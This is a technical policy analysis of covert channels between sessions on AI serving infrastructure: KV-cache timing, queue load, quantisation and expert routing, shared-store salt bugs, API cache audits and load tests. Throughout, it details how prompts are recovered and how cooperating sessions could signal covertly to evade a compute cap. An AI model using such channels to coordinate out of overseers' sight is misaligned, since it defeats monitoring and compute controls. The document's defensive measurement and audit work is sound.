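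### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how to run an untrusted program without letting it pass on what it learns. Suppose a customer gives private figures to a tax program owned by someone else. The program needs the figures to do its job, but its owner wants a copy of them.

Lampson listed ways for a program to leak its user's data to the program's owner. It could store the data until the owner next runs it, save the data in a file, send a message or encode the data in the bill. It could lock and unlock a file in a pattern that the owner's other programs can detect. Or it could compute heavily to signal a 1 and pause to signal a 0, while the owner watches the machine slow down and speed up. This last channel is noisy, but with suitable coding the data will get through if the program has any effect on the machine's speed, however small.

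Lampson called channels like the last one covert, because nobody intended them to carry information. AI services have versions of most items on the list, including the bill. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), a design for hiding cache use between requests, notes that a service may report how much of a prompt it found in its cache and charge less for that part. A customer could then learn from an invoice that another request had recently used the same text.

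One remedy is to prevent the confined program from keeping any memory between calls or contacting any other program. Lampson dismissed this as "quite impractical", since even reading input involves the operating system. A looser rule requires anything the confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. For an AI session, this rule covers every tool, website and sub-agent the session can reach, which is why the draft's communication condition includes links through tools and third sessions.

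In Lampson's problem, the program is designed to send the message, and its owner is trying to receive it. A customer who splits one large job among supposedly separate sessions can likewise set them up to exchange messages, so a compute rule has to assume that the sending and receiving sessions are cooperating.

### Noninterference, with two sessions on one machine

The standard definition of complete separation comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test this, take any sequence of commands, w, that the machine might receive from everyone. Delete the commands that came from user A. User B must see the same outputs either way:

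what B sees after w = what B sees after w without A's commands

This has to hold for every possible sequence.

Suppose sessions A and B share a machine that handles one request at a time and takes two seconds for each. A submits a request, and B submits one immediately afterwards. A's text never enters B's context, so B gets the same words whether or not A submitted a request. If only the words count as output, A does not interfere with B. But A's request makes B wait four seconds instead of two, so A does interfere with B if the time of the reply also counts as output. A could use this delay to send B one bit per round, by submitting a request to signal 1 and no request to signal 0.

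The result therefore depends on what counts as output in the model. Goguen and Meseguer include everything the system shows its users, but not what users learn by other routes. The model doesn't cover a person copying text from one browser window to another. A provider's servers could therefore satisfy noninterference while a customer coordinated a thousand sessions.

The definition also allows session A to affect session C, and C to affect session B, without A affecting B. For example, C might read A's report and then post an unrelated weather forecast, which B reads. A regulator who treated all sessions connected by a chain of links as one system would therefore sometimes count too much compute.

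### Why shared hardware fails the test

Real servers have many equivalents of the two-second queue. A reply comes back sooner if the prompt's KV cache already exists, a pass through the chips takes longer when the batch contains more text, and sessions compete for connections to memory. Through any of these, one session can change when another session's reply arrives.

Strict noninterference would require separate chips for each session, or fixed time slots that no other session could use, even when the assigned session was idle. The US National Computer Security Center's guide to covert channels, one of *The Rainbow Books*, explains that designers cannot divide some shared hardware between users. Programs with different security levels can take turns on it, but in the worst case this leaves all but one of the processors idle. In AI serving, taking turns would rule out batching sessions together.

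Another idea was to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner considered this in 1975 but noticed that users can also tell time without the system's clock. An AI customer, for example, can time replies on their own computer. Lipner concluded that designers could close Lampson's other channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

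Noninterference is also an all-or-nothing test, so a machine that leaks one bit a year fails it, as does one that leaks a million bits a second. Millen (1987) showed in *Covert Channel Capacity* how to measure the leak by treating the machine as a noisy communication channel. In Millen's example, a machine has two states, 0 and 1. Any input from any of three users flips the state, and each user can see the state. User A interferes with user B, since one flip by A changes what B sees. But if the third user is equally likely to have made an odd or an even number of flips, B learns nothing about A.

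In general, if the other users' flips are even in number with probability q, each look at the machine can carry at most

capacity = 1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 when q is one half, so the channel carries no information, and 0 when q is 0 or 1, so the channel carries a full bit.

Strangers' traffic on an AI service acts like the third user, because one more session is hard to notice when thousands come and go unpredictably. A customer who fills most of a machine with their own requests removes that protection, because they already know what nearly all of its traffic is. Noninterference always assumes this worst case, which is why Millen calls it pessimistic.

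### Limits in bits per second

The US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computers, published in the 1980s, accepted that slow covert channels would remain. They treated anything above 100 bits a second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. As *The Rainbow Books* summarise the guidelines, designers should:

- eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits a second wherever possible
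- slow down any that they cannot eliminate to 1 bit a second or less, again where possible
- be able to audit the use of channels faster than 0.1 bits a second
- ignore anything slower.

Slowing a channel reduced performance far less than removing it. One system on a VAX computer randomised the clocks available to programs and lost only 5 to 6 per cent of its performance. Dummy programs that made random changes to shared resources could remove up to about 75 per cent of a typical channel's capacity, though they also used some of the machine's time.

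The guide told evaluators to measure a channel at its best, with perfect timing and no one else on the machine. An AI regulator should ask for the same, since a customer could choose a quiet hour or rent the whole machine. But the criteria did not require evaluators to add up channels that a spy could use in parallel, which would be a serious omission for an AI service. If the limit were 1 bit a second for each pair of sessions, a session could in principle receive ten million bits a second from ten million others. The limit should apply to the total a session receives from all others.

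### Advantage

A bit rate depends on both how much each observation reveals and how often the observer can make one. Researchers who study leaks from AI services usually report the first of these, as an advantage.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a text was already in the cache, and both cases are equally likely beforehand. Replies are fast 90 per cent of the time if the text was cached and 20 per cent of the time if it was not. The best strategy is to guess "cached" after a fast reply and "not cached" after a slow one, which is right 85 per cent of the time. The observer's advantage is 0.7, because 85 per cent is 70 per cent of the way from blind guessing (50 per cent) to certainty (100 per cent).

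Mathematicians call the same number the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities. It is half the sum of the differences in probability for each possible observation, ignoring their signs. Here, the probabilities of "fast" and "slow" each differ by 0.7, so the distance is half of 1.4, or 0.7. No observer can do better than this from one observation. Sun and Xiao define a defence as secure if the total variation distance between the distributions of reply times with and without a hidden cache hit is at most a chosen limit.

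### The load-visibility theorem

An observer can look for a cache hit directly, by sending the text and timing the reply, or indirectly, by timing unrelated requests, which may finish sooner because the hit left the machine with less work. Sun and Xiao prove a limit on the indirect method.

Consider a request that arrives and finds its text in the cache, the same request when it does not find it, and the same moment with no such request at all. Load visibility is the advantage with which other requests can tell that the request is there. If it is Λₕ when the request hits the cache and Λₘ when it misses, then:

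advantage in telling a hit from a miss ≤ Λₕ + Λₘ

The proof is the triangle inequality, which holds because total variation is a distance. The distance between "hit" and "miss" is at most the distance from "hit" to "no request" plus the distance from "no request" to "miss". If someone can use other requests to detect this one with an advantage of 0.01 when it hits and 0.03 when it misses, they can distinguish a hit from a miss with an advantage of at most 0.04.

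The theorem holds for any queue or scheduler, so a provider can use it without modelling its own software. The provider can also test for load visibility before it shares any caches, by checking whether a long prompt detectably affects other requests. The test assumes that if two requests take the same route, one that needs at least as much work as the other is at least as easy to detect. When Sun and Xiao ran such tests on three commercial services, they detected no effect beyond measurement noise.

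An attacker can also combine direct and indirect observations, and two that reveal nothing separately can reveal a secret together. Sun and Xiao give an example that amounts to a coin toss. A random event in the server makes other requests either fast or slow, with equal chances. The attacker's probe runs at the same speed as those requests if it hit the cache and at the opposite speed if it missed. Either reply time alone reveals nothing about the cache, but an attacker who sees both knows whether the probe hit. Their paper therefore has a second bound for the combined view, with stricter conditions. A regulator could not approve a service just because it passed a separate test for each channel.

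The first bound is also too narrow for a compute rule. It covers only a sender who chooses between a hit and a miss, but a cooperating session can also signal by sending a request or staying silent. The receiver's advantage then equals the load visibility. If the sender submits a hundred requests at once and each adds as much as 0.005 to that advantage, the total could reach 0.5. A provider should therefore test the largest burst that an account can send, even if a single request is invisible.

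### How much a covert channel could carry

An advantage can be converted into bits. On their own test machines, Sun and Xiao detected hits with an advantage of up to 0.98 without protection and at most 0.07 with it. Suppose two sessions use the cache to send a message of 4,000 bytes, which is 32,000 bits or about 1,000 tokens of text.

The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a long list of random texts. To send a 1, the sender submits the next text on the list, which puts it in the cache. To send a 0, the sender submits something else. The receiver then submits the listed text as a probe and times the reply. Each text can be used for only one reading on each machine, because the probe itself puts the text in the cache.

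If both kinds of mistake are equally likely, an advantage of 0.98 means 1 per cent of readings are wrong. Millen's formula gives 1 − H(0.01), or about 0.92 bits per probe. An advantage of 0.07 means 46.5 per cent of readings are wrong, and 1 − H(0.465) is about 0.0035 bits. The middle row of the table uses an advantage of 0.175, the upper end of the statistical uncertainty around the 0.07 estimate.

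| Advantage | Wrong readings | Bits per probe | Probes for 4,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1% | 0.92 | 35,000 |
| 0.175 | 41% | 0.022 | 1.4 million |
| 0.07 | 46.5% | 0.0035 | 9 million |

When the advantage is small, halving it cuts the capacity to a quarter. This is why the protected service has about 260 times less capacity per probe, although its advantage is only 14 times lower.

These figures cover only this channel and assume ideal error-correcting codes, independent errors and one yes-or-no reading per probe. Real codes would need more probes. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, sending even one bit may take considerable processing.

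The assumption about mistakes may understate how much the channel can carry. If instead 7 probes in 100 give a certain answer and the other 93 reveal nothing, the advantage is still 0.07, but each probe carries 0.07 bits on average. That is twenty times as much, so the message needs only about 460,000 probes. No channel with two signals and this advantage can carry more. A regulator who knows the advantage but not the pattern of errors should therefore assume 0.07 bits per probe.

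Even the unprotected channel would be an inefficient way to cooperate. The 0.98 came from texts of 16,384 tokens. Either the sender or the receiver has to process each new text in full, so moving less than one bit takes about sixteen times as much computing as writing the whole message. All 35,000 probes would use about 10²⁰ FLOP in the running example, as much as an ordinary session uses in 130 days. Shorter texts would take less computing but be harder to detect, and a channel that worked through load might take even less.

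### Leaking a secret and sharing a task

How much leakage is acceptable depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. *The Rainbow Books* acknowledge that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit a second, and give two examples. In the first, a computer holds 10,000 classified satellite images and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits a second. A spy would need about 200 seconds to steal one image and would have less than 0.2 per cent of the collection after an hour, a threat *The Rainbow Books* consider negligible. In the second, the computer holds a 64-bit encryption key that is used for eight hours. A channel of only 0.1 bits a second would reveal the key in under 11 minutes, so they suggest a limit of 0.002 bits a second.

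A compute rule could tolerate leaks between sessions that a privacy rule should not. Privacy is like the example of the key, because a few bits can reveal a password or a diagnosis, and the harm is done once they leak. Joint work on a task is usually more like the example of the images, because the sessions have to keep exchanging plans, findings and corrections. An agent in the running example writes about 1,600 bits a second, or 30,000 tokens in ten minutes. Through a leak of 1 bit a second, it could receive only about 19 tokens in that time.

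One compute-verification proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), already takes this approach. It aims to stop data-centre operators from hiding "significant amounts" of information in outgoing traffic, but does not require the hidden amount to be zero.

Some joint work, however, needs very little communication. If ten million sessions search for the same answer, 24 bits are enough to identify the one that found it, and one bit is enough to signal that a session should abandon a dead end. A limit of 1 bit a second would slow a team of agents writing software far more than a search in which each agent mostly works alone. The draft's orchestration condition covers such searches, whatever the bit rate, but it relies on the customer's declaration. For the most dangerous searches, a regulator might want a limit much closer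 to the one for encryption keys.

A compute rule requires isolation between more sessions than privacy does. Providers generally share caches only within an account, on the assumption that a customer's requests don't need to be protected from one another. Sun and Xiao found that this arrangement leaked about as much as no isolation when the probe came from the victim's own account. That may be acceptable for privacy if one person owns all the sessions. But a customer who wants to exceed a compute cap would most naturally run many sessions in one account, and isolation between accounts would not separate them.

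The draft counts each account's sessions together by default, which avoids the problem for most customers. But a developer that claims the exemption for its own users would need isolation between those users, which a provider's ordinary privacy settings may not supply. A regulator also could not rely on complaints to expose a fault. People have reason to report a leak of their secrets, but customers may welcome a fault that lets their own sessions secretly help one another.

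## Laboratory experiments on what passes between sessions

Nobody outside a commercial AI service can see what passes between two of its sessions, so researchers install open-source serving software on their own machines and act as both customers. Because they know exactly what was sent in one session, they can measure how much of it can be detected from the other. Most use vLLM or SGLang, two popular programs that queue requests, manage the KV cache and run the model.

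### What a shared cache gives away

vLLM stores the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens. It labels each block with a code computed from the block's text and the label of the block before it. Two requests that begin with the same words produce the same labels, so the second picks up the first one's stored results. The label doesn't record who sent the text, so by default any customer's request can hit an entry that another customer's request created. An operator can prevent this with a salt, an extra value that goes into the first label and so changes all the later ones. Requests with different salts never match. According to Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, vLLM added the option after a security disclosure in 2025.

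A cache hit makes the reply start sooner, so someone can guess how another person's prompt begins, check the guess by timing a reply, and then extend it piece by piece. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collects the results of three studies that recovered prompts this way. PromptPeek had a success rate of 95 per cent for whole prompts and up to 99 per cent for parts of prompts, with 148 to 306 requests per token. Early Bird succeeded 89 per cent of the time, with about 113 requests per token. InputSnatch's success rate ranged from 43 to 100 per cent across 13 areas of law.

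Pennas and colleagues found that the timing gap grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrank on faster chips. With a model of half a billion parameters it was negligible. It also disappeared on busy machines, because requests waited in the queue for much longer than the time the cache saved.

Heavy traffic on a commercial service protects only the timing of the request that hit. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, studied the requests waiting behind it. When a hit removes 1,024 tokens of work from a queue, every request behind it moves up by the same amount. On an idle machine with an 8-billion-parameter model, all 16 requests behind such a hit finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. A customer can therefore send a guess along with a burst of short requests, and time the short requests instead.

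Sun and Xiao tested this while replaying recorded traffic on one machine at up to half its capacity. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the reply time of the guess itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19 under load, on the scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (certainty). The surrounding requests gave an advantage of at least 0.98. In another test, a victim asked questions of a system that looks up Wikipedia passages, and the attacker had to identify which of four passages it had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97 per cent of the time on an idle machine and 85 per cent at half capacity, compared with 25 per cent by chance. However, the attacker knew when the victim would ask, which an outsider usually would not.

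These results are a bigger problem for privacy than for a compute cap. Each reading answers one yes-or-no question and takes 17,000 to 22,000 tokens of processing. Cooperating sessions could signal with less processing by delaying each other's requests in the queue. If removing 1,024 tokens of work speeds up the requests behind by 68 milliseconds, adding 1,024 tokens should slow them by about as much. On an idle machine, this method might carry roughly ten bits a second. That would exceed the limit of 1 bit a second in the old US criteria for trusted computers, but it is less than one per cent of the 1,600 bits a second that an agent in the running example writes.

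### A shared store that dropped the isolation setting

A salt separates entries in one machine's cache. Large services often add a second store that many machines share, so that each can reuse text that another has processed. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* that this store can undo the separation. The connector, the program that links vLLM to the store, computes new labels from the text and a few facts about the model, but it doesn't receive the salt. All three independently written connectors they examined left out the salt.

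Experiments on models from seven families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, confirmed the problem. A request with a different salt from the victim's missed the victim's entries when the shared store was off, but loaded them when it was on. By timing replies from a separate copy of the serving software, an attacker could pick the victim's prompt out of 100 candidates 93 per cent of the time, and out of ten candidates every time. The attack required a candidate list that included the right prompt, and it stopped working when the store was under heavy load. The experiments also ran on single computers, not on a real fleet.

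SGLang had the same fault in release 0.5.8.post1, where a request with a different salt reused 1,024 tokens of another customer's cached text, but in release 0.5.20 such a request reused none. Two providers could therefore both truthfully say that they run SGLang with isolation switched on, even if only one of them actually keeps customers' cached text separate. Any claim of isolation should name the release, the connector and the settings, and the provider should repeat the tests after every update.

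The missing details can also change a session's output. Operators often serve several customised versions of one model by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each. The vLLM connectors also left out the adapter's identity, so a session could pick up entries from another customer's version without any attack, as long as the two customers' prompts began alike. Song and colleagues trained one adapter to label film reviews correctly and another to reverse the labels. When requests for the reversed version picked up entries from the standard one, their accuracy at the reversed task fell from 94 to 64 per cent.

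How often requests would load the wrong model version's entries depends on routing. On four machines running two versions of a model, 10 per cent of requests did so when the router balanced the load, and almost none did when it kept sending similar requests to the same machine.

The draft exemption lets two sessions reuse the KV cache of text that both contain, on the assumption that the stored results match what fresh processing would produce. The results match only if both sessions run exactly the same weights, so the exemption should require that.

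Song and colleagues fixed the fault by adding the missing details to the labels. Any change in the time to load an entry was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. But the store then has to keep a separate copy for each model version and each salt. With four such classes, the same prompts took up 856 megabytes instead of 214. When the copies no longer fitted in a store of fixed size, throughput fell from 42 requests a second to 15.

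### What separation costs

Separate caches also make the chips process the same text again for each customer. Chu and colleagues compared a cache for each user with one that all users shared. Separate caches raised the time to first token, the wait before a reply starts, by 2.3 to 8.9 per cent on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9 per cent on a 70-billion-parameter model.

Giving each user a separate cache reduces performance more when different users' prompts have more in common. In simulations by Pennas and colleagues, separate caches did about as well as a shared one when users repeated only their own prompts, but never produced a hit when users repeated only one another's.

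Both teams designed compromises. SafeKV, from Chu and colleagues, treats every new entry as private and shares it only if a series of filters finds nothing sensitive. This removed up to 41 per cent of the delay that full separation added. CacheSolidarity, from Pennas and colleagues, does not inspect the content. It allows the first reuse of a text by a different user, then stops other users from reusing whatever follows the shared part. Compared with separate caches, it increased cache reuse by up to 70 per cent and reduced latency by up to 30 per cent. Pennas and colleagues estimate that each system leaves 3 to 4 per cent of prompts unprotected.

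Neither compromise would stop two cooperating sessions from communicating. They could signal with random text, which SafeKV's filters are unlikely to classify as private. They could also use each text only once, because CacheSolidarity allows the first reuse. When Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity's published code, they detected that first reuse with an advantage of about 0.98. To cut the advantage to 0.1 on an idle machine, random delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on the length of the shared text and how the attacker arranged the requests.

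They also proved that any benefit a customer can notice from other people's cached text is itself a signal. Suppose customers within ordinary rate limits can detect one another's cached text with an advantage of at most ε. Text from k other accounts can then shorten a customer's average wait by at most:

gain ≤ k × ε × R

Here R is the longest a request can wait before it times out. With an advantage of 0.01, one other account and a ten-second timeout, the customer can gain at most a tenth of a second. If nothing leaks, the customer gains no time and only the provider saves.

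Isonomy, Sun and Xiao's own design, lets the provider keep the savings. All requests share one cache, but each is isolated by default. When a request matches cached text from outside its group, the software uses the stored results but delays the reply until it would have been ready without them. The customer also pays as if the chips had recomputed those results.

Working out when the reply would have been ready is hard because the skipped work never runs. The request might also have gone to a different machine if the text had not been in the cache, so Isonomy first determines which machine would have received it. In prediction mode, it estimates how long the work would have taken in that machine's queue and adds a random margin to cover errors. In execution mode, it reserves the time that the skipped work would have taken and lets other waiting requests use it.

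Sun and Xiao got their figures of up to 0.98 without protection and at most 0.07 with it by testing both modes with an 8-billion-parameter model on up to eight machines. The table gives the throughput of two fully loaded machines in prediction mode, as a share of their throughput with unprotected sharing.

| Traffic | Separate cache for each account | Isonomy, prediction mode |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, mostly repeating text from the same account | 94.5% | 98.4% |
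| Synthetic, with many documents common to several accounts | 80.2% | 97.7% |
| Recorded conversations, without account labels | – | 98.4% |

Isonomy separated every request and still outperformed a system that separated only accounts, because it could reuse text from anyone. But on the first kind of traffic, it delayed replies that had hit the cache by an average of 340 milliseconds, and other replies by 19. Throughput may also drop at scale. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a cluster of 4,096 machines, where far more text would be reusable, prediction mode would keep about 85 per cent of unprotected throughput.

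Execution mode was much slower. It often had to fill the reserved time with dummy work because no waiting request had the right shape. Its throughput was only 7 to 26 per cent higher than with no reuse, and lower than with a separate cache for each account.

A compute rule could require less separation, because requests within one session would not need to be isolated from each other. In the first kind of traffic, 89 per cent of the reusable text came from earlier in the same conversation. When Sun and Xiao let requests share freely within a conversation and hid all other hits, even execution mode matched the throughput of unprotected sharing. That was a single run on synthetic traffic, but it suggests that ordinary chats would lose little throughput. Separation would reduce throughput more for large numbers of agents that start from the same long instructions, which are the sessions a regulator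 would most want to keep apart.

### Sessions in the same batch

Caching mainly affects when a reply arrives, but batching can affect its content, because other sessions can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. *Detent* (2026) traces this to the serving software, which picks a version of each calculation based on the batch size. The versions group the additions differently, so they round differently.

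Quantisation, which speeds up a model by rounding its numbers to a coarser scale, can link sessions much more strongly. Some software sets that scale as it runs, from the largest and smallest numbers in the whole batch. Suppose one session's numbers lie between −1 and 1, and the software divides that range into 255 steps of about 0.008 each. If another session in the batch produces a 9, the range becomes −1 to 9 and each step grows to about 0.039, so the first session's numbers are rounded five times as coarsely.

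Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, used this effect to recover another session's text with 99.6 to 100 per cent accuracy per token. Their test favoured the attacker, who shared a batch with only one other session, knew the model and could see the probability it gave to each chosen word. Larger batches and a mix of hardware would add noise. The leak came from the default settings of a vLLM option that quantises to 8-bit floating-point numbers as the model runs. Using a separate scale for each token eliminates the leak, and many serving programs already do this.

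This leak could be a far more useful channel for cooperating sessions than the cache. In principle, they could agree on two words with clearly different effects and send one bit with each token. At 50 tokens a second, they would send 50 bits a second with almost no extra processing. A regulator should therefore treat the quantisation setting as part of any isolation claim.

Mixture-of-experts models create another link between sessions. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In some designs, an expert accepts a limited number of tokens from each batch, so one session's tokens can crowd out another's. Foerster and colleagues describe two 2024 attacks on such models. In one, Yona and colleagues recovered a victim's prompt by exploiting how experts chose between equally ranked tokens. In the other, Hayes and colleagues manipulated a victim's output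 by overfilling the experts. The prompt-stealing attack requires a particular kind of routing, and Sun and Xiao note that the attacker must know the model's internals and control the victim's batch.

These models also complicate timing defences, because calculation time depends on which experts the text activates. Isonomy's execution mode at first leaked hits on one of them, with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87. Sun and Xiao reduced the advantage to at most 0.034 by filling the reserved time with copies of the text that the request had skipped, which activate the same experts.

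Software can also stop other sessions from influencing a session's output. *CoRun* (2026) defines a calculation as batch-invariant if a request's output does not depend on the rest of the batch or on the request's position in it. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab introduced batch-invariant kernels, routines that achieve this by always adding numbers in the same order. But in a test by *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed these kernels forced the whole batch to use them, and throughput fell by 56 per cent. *BlockLock* (2026) found that they more than doubled latency.

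Keeping the fast routines and giving them batches of a constant shape, so that the software always makes the same choices, adds less overhead. BlockLock's version added 5.4 to 6.9 per cent to latency on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters with batches of four. CoRun pads its batches for the same purpose, while Detent fixes the information that the software uses to choose a routine. A provider's existing software may not offer any of this. LLM-42 describes vLLM as using batch-invariant kernels, whereas Sun and Xiao list them as missing from release 0.26.

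A compute rule need not require batch invariance, because ordinary rounding differences carry nothing useful from one session to another. Batch invariance also does not address timing, but it would make isolation easier to demonstrate. A provider could rerun a session alone, and any difference in the output would point to a real link between sessions, such as a shared quantisation scale.

### From test machines to a private service

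These experiments can prove that a channel exists in a particular release and that a defence closes it there, but they can't establish how a private service behaves, because that depends on settings the provider may not publish. In Sun and Xiao's tests on four machines, timing the surrounding requests detected a cached text of 1,024 tokens with an advantage of 0.60 to 0.71 when the router preferentially sent requests to the machine that already held the text. When the router didn't take the cache into account, the advantage was at most 0.11, although sending a copy of the guess to every machine raised it to between 0.34 and 0.41. On chips for which vLLM processes 8,192 tokens at a time instead of 2,048, the same method's advantage was at most 0.45.

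Isonomy is secure only if customers can't detect one another's load, which is one such unknown. It delays only the request that hit the cache, and this kind of defence can fail. In Sun and Xiao's own experiments, even when that request was perfectly disguised, the requests queued behind it revealed the hit with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on both vLLM and SGLang. The advantage of 0.07 against Isonomy comes from timing only the replies to the guesses themselves. The case for using Isonomy therefore rests more on Sun and Xiao's load tests of three commercial services than on the laboratory results.

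## What audits of live services show

Outsiders can test whether a commercial service shares cached text between accounts, without knowing its settings, by opening two accounts, sending requests from both and timing the replies. Such tests have found unrelated users sharing a cache on several services, and providers have since changed which users can share one.

### The audit of 17 services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services in September and early October 2024. They used each service's API, the interface other companies' programs use to send requests to a model.

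Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters, so nobody else could plausibly have sent the same text. The team sent a prompt from one account up to 25 times to cache it. From a second account, they then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and measured the time to the first token. For comparison, they also timed entirely new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order.

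If the two accounts don't share a cache, the two sets of timings should differ only by chance. The team compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the cut-off time that best separates the two sets:

gap = share of possible hits that arrive by the cut-off − share of new prompts that arrive by the cut-off

Suppose a service answers 70 per cent of the possible hits within 300 milliseconds, but only 20 per cent of the new prompts. The gap is 0.5, which is also the advantage of an observer who guesses "cached" whenever a reply takes less than 300 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues reported a cache only if a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred million tests.

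An audit of 17 providers tested first for prompt caching within one account, then for caches shared between users in the same organisation, and finally for caches shared between unrelated customers. Eight of the providers cached prompts, and seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. On most of these services, sending the prompt once was enough to reveal the cache.

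The boundary for cache sharing could differ between two models from one company. At OpenAI, only users within the same organisation shared a cache for the chat model GPT-4o mini, but all customers shared the cache for an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search. Azure's shared cache was also for an embedding model. A provider that claims isolation should therefore name the model the claim covers.

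The embedding model also returned slightly different numbers when a reply was fast enough to suggest a cache hit. Gu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI stored the cached values at lower precision. A cache hit can therefore sometimes show in the content of a reply as well as its timing.

The audit is better at proving that a cache exists than at ruling one out. With 250 timings of each kind, a gap must reach about 0.27 to pass the audit's strict test, so the audit would have missed weaker leaks. For example, the timing test found nothing on DeepSeek's service, even though DeepSeek had a cache and told customers how many of their tokens came from it. Those token counts confirmed DeepSeek's statement that it kept users' caches separate. Detecting an advantage of 0.07, the highest that Sun and Xiao measured against their own defence, would take roughly 4,000 timings of each kind. That is affordable,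 since the audit's largest tests on the chat services cost between $1.69 and $8.44 each.

The team could not reconstruct anyone's prompt. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and one wrong guess ends the search because the cache matches only identical text.

The researchers told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI closed the shared embedding cache before the paper came out.

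### Where the boundaries are now

The current documentation of four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft) does not describe a cache that unrelated customers share. The practices of the smaller companies in the audit are less certain, because Gu and colleagues did not list which of them had stopped sharing. Fireworks, one of the original seven, now lets customers isolate individual requests, according to Sun and Xiao.

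Anthropic's own API has the narrowest default boundary for cache sharing. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, organisations never share caches, and neither do workspaces, which are subdivisions a customer can create within an organisation. When customers use the same models through Amazon Bedrock, the whole organisation shares a cache.

Anthropic and Google describe the isolation boundary for Claude on Google Cloud differently. Anthropic gives it as the organisation, whereas Google's *Prompt caching* gives it as the project, a smaller unit. The rule may have changed, since Google's page lists older models, or the companies may use the terms differently. A regulator would have to establish which description is right before relying on either.

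OpenAI does not share caches between organisations or between the regions where it processes data. A developer can also attach a key to each request to separate its own customers or users, which "helps prevent cache-hit probing". For newer models, however, OpenAI describes the key's purpose mainly as separate "cache accounting". An inspector would need to check whether the key stops the chips from reusing another user's cached text or only changes the bill and the reported number of cached tokens.

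Google's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* describes a cache for Gemini models that is separate for each project and holds data for up to 24 hours. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* states that caching on Azure cannot be turned off, and another copy of the page states that caches are not shared between subscriptions, the units that Azure bills.

| Service | Is caching on by default? | Who can share a cached text |
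|---|---|---|
| Claude through Anthropic's API | No, except for its Managed Agents | One workspace |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | No | One organisation |
| Claude through Google Cloud | No | One organisation or one project |
| OpenAI's API | Yes | One organisation, within a region |
| Gemini through Google Cloud | Yes | One project |
| OpenAI models through Azure | Yes | One subscription |

Documentation describes how a company intends its service to work, but only a test can confirm that it works that way. Ryan Fahey's *CacheProbe* (2026) found that three providers kept accounts' caches separate when customers used them directly, but that customers shared caches when they went through OpenRouter, a reseller that pools its users behind shared credentials.

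Within these boundaries, a customer can detect cache hits without timing responses, because both Anthropic and OpenAI report how many tokens of each request came from the cache. Two sessions could therefore signal through agreed texts and read each bit from their own usage figures. On OpenAI's newer models, each text must be at least 1,024 tokens long, but a customer could send many such requests in parallel and easily exceed 1 bit a second.

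### Load tests on three services

Sessions with separate caches may still compete for the same chips. Sun and Xiao tested whether customers can notice this on small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

In each trial, the auditors sent either a long prompt of about 100,000 tokens or more, or a short one of 64 tokens. They sent four short requests just before it and 16 just after, all within a few hundredths of a second. If the long prompt held up a queue that the later requests joined, replies to those requests should have taken longer than they did after a short prompt. All the text was random and new, so nothing came from a cache.

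| Service | Trials | Delay to the long prompt's own reply | Advantage from its own timing | Advantage from a neighbour's timing (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3,000 | 1,405 ms | 0.997 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 400 | 381 ms | 0.793 | 0.037 |
| Gemini | 384 | 759 ms | 0.992 | 0.035 |

The long prompt clearly delayed its own reply, so the test could detect extra work. Predictions based on the neighbours' timings were no better than guessing. The three upper bounds are the largest advantages over guessing that are consistent with the data at 95 per cent confidence, and all were within the range that measurement noise alone would produce.

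For a compute cap, this is good evidence that a session can't send much to a stranger's session by submitting one long prompt at a time. The bounds in the table are for one neighbour. When Sun and Xiao combined all 16 later requests, the highest upper bound was 0.168 bits per trial, because fewer independent observations leave more uncertainty. Even at that rate, two sessions would need about 190,000 trials to send a 1,000-token message, and the sender would process more than nine billion tokens.

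But the services chose the machines, so the neighbours may seldom have shared one with the long prompt. To make sharing more likely, Sun and Xiao ran a version where every request began with the same cached text. OpenAI sends such requests to machines that hold the text, while the other two companies don't document how they route them. The upper bounds for one neighbour rose as high as 0.138. That was still within the noise, but with fewer than 200 trials on each service, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

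Cooperating sessions could also produce a clearer signal than the test did. The largest burst was ten prompts of 4,096 tokens, sent only to Anthropic's service. A customer with a high rate limit could send hundreds of long prompts at once, or wait for a quiet hour, when less background traffic hides the signal. Renting a group of machines that few others use would reduce that traffic even more.

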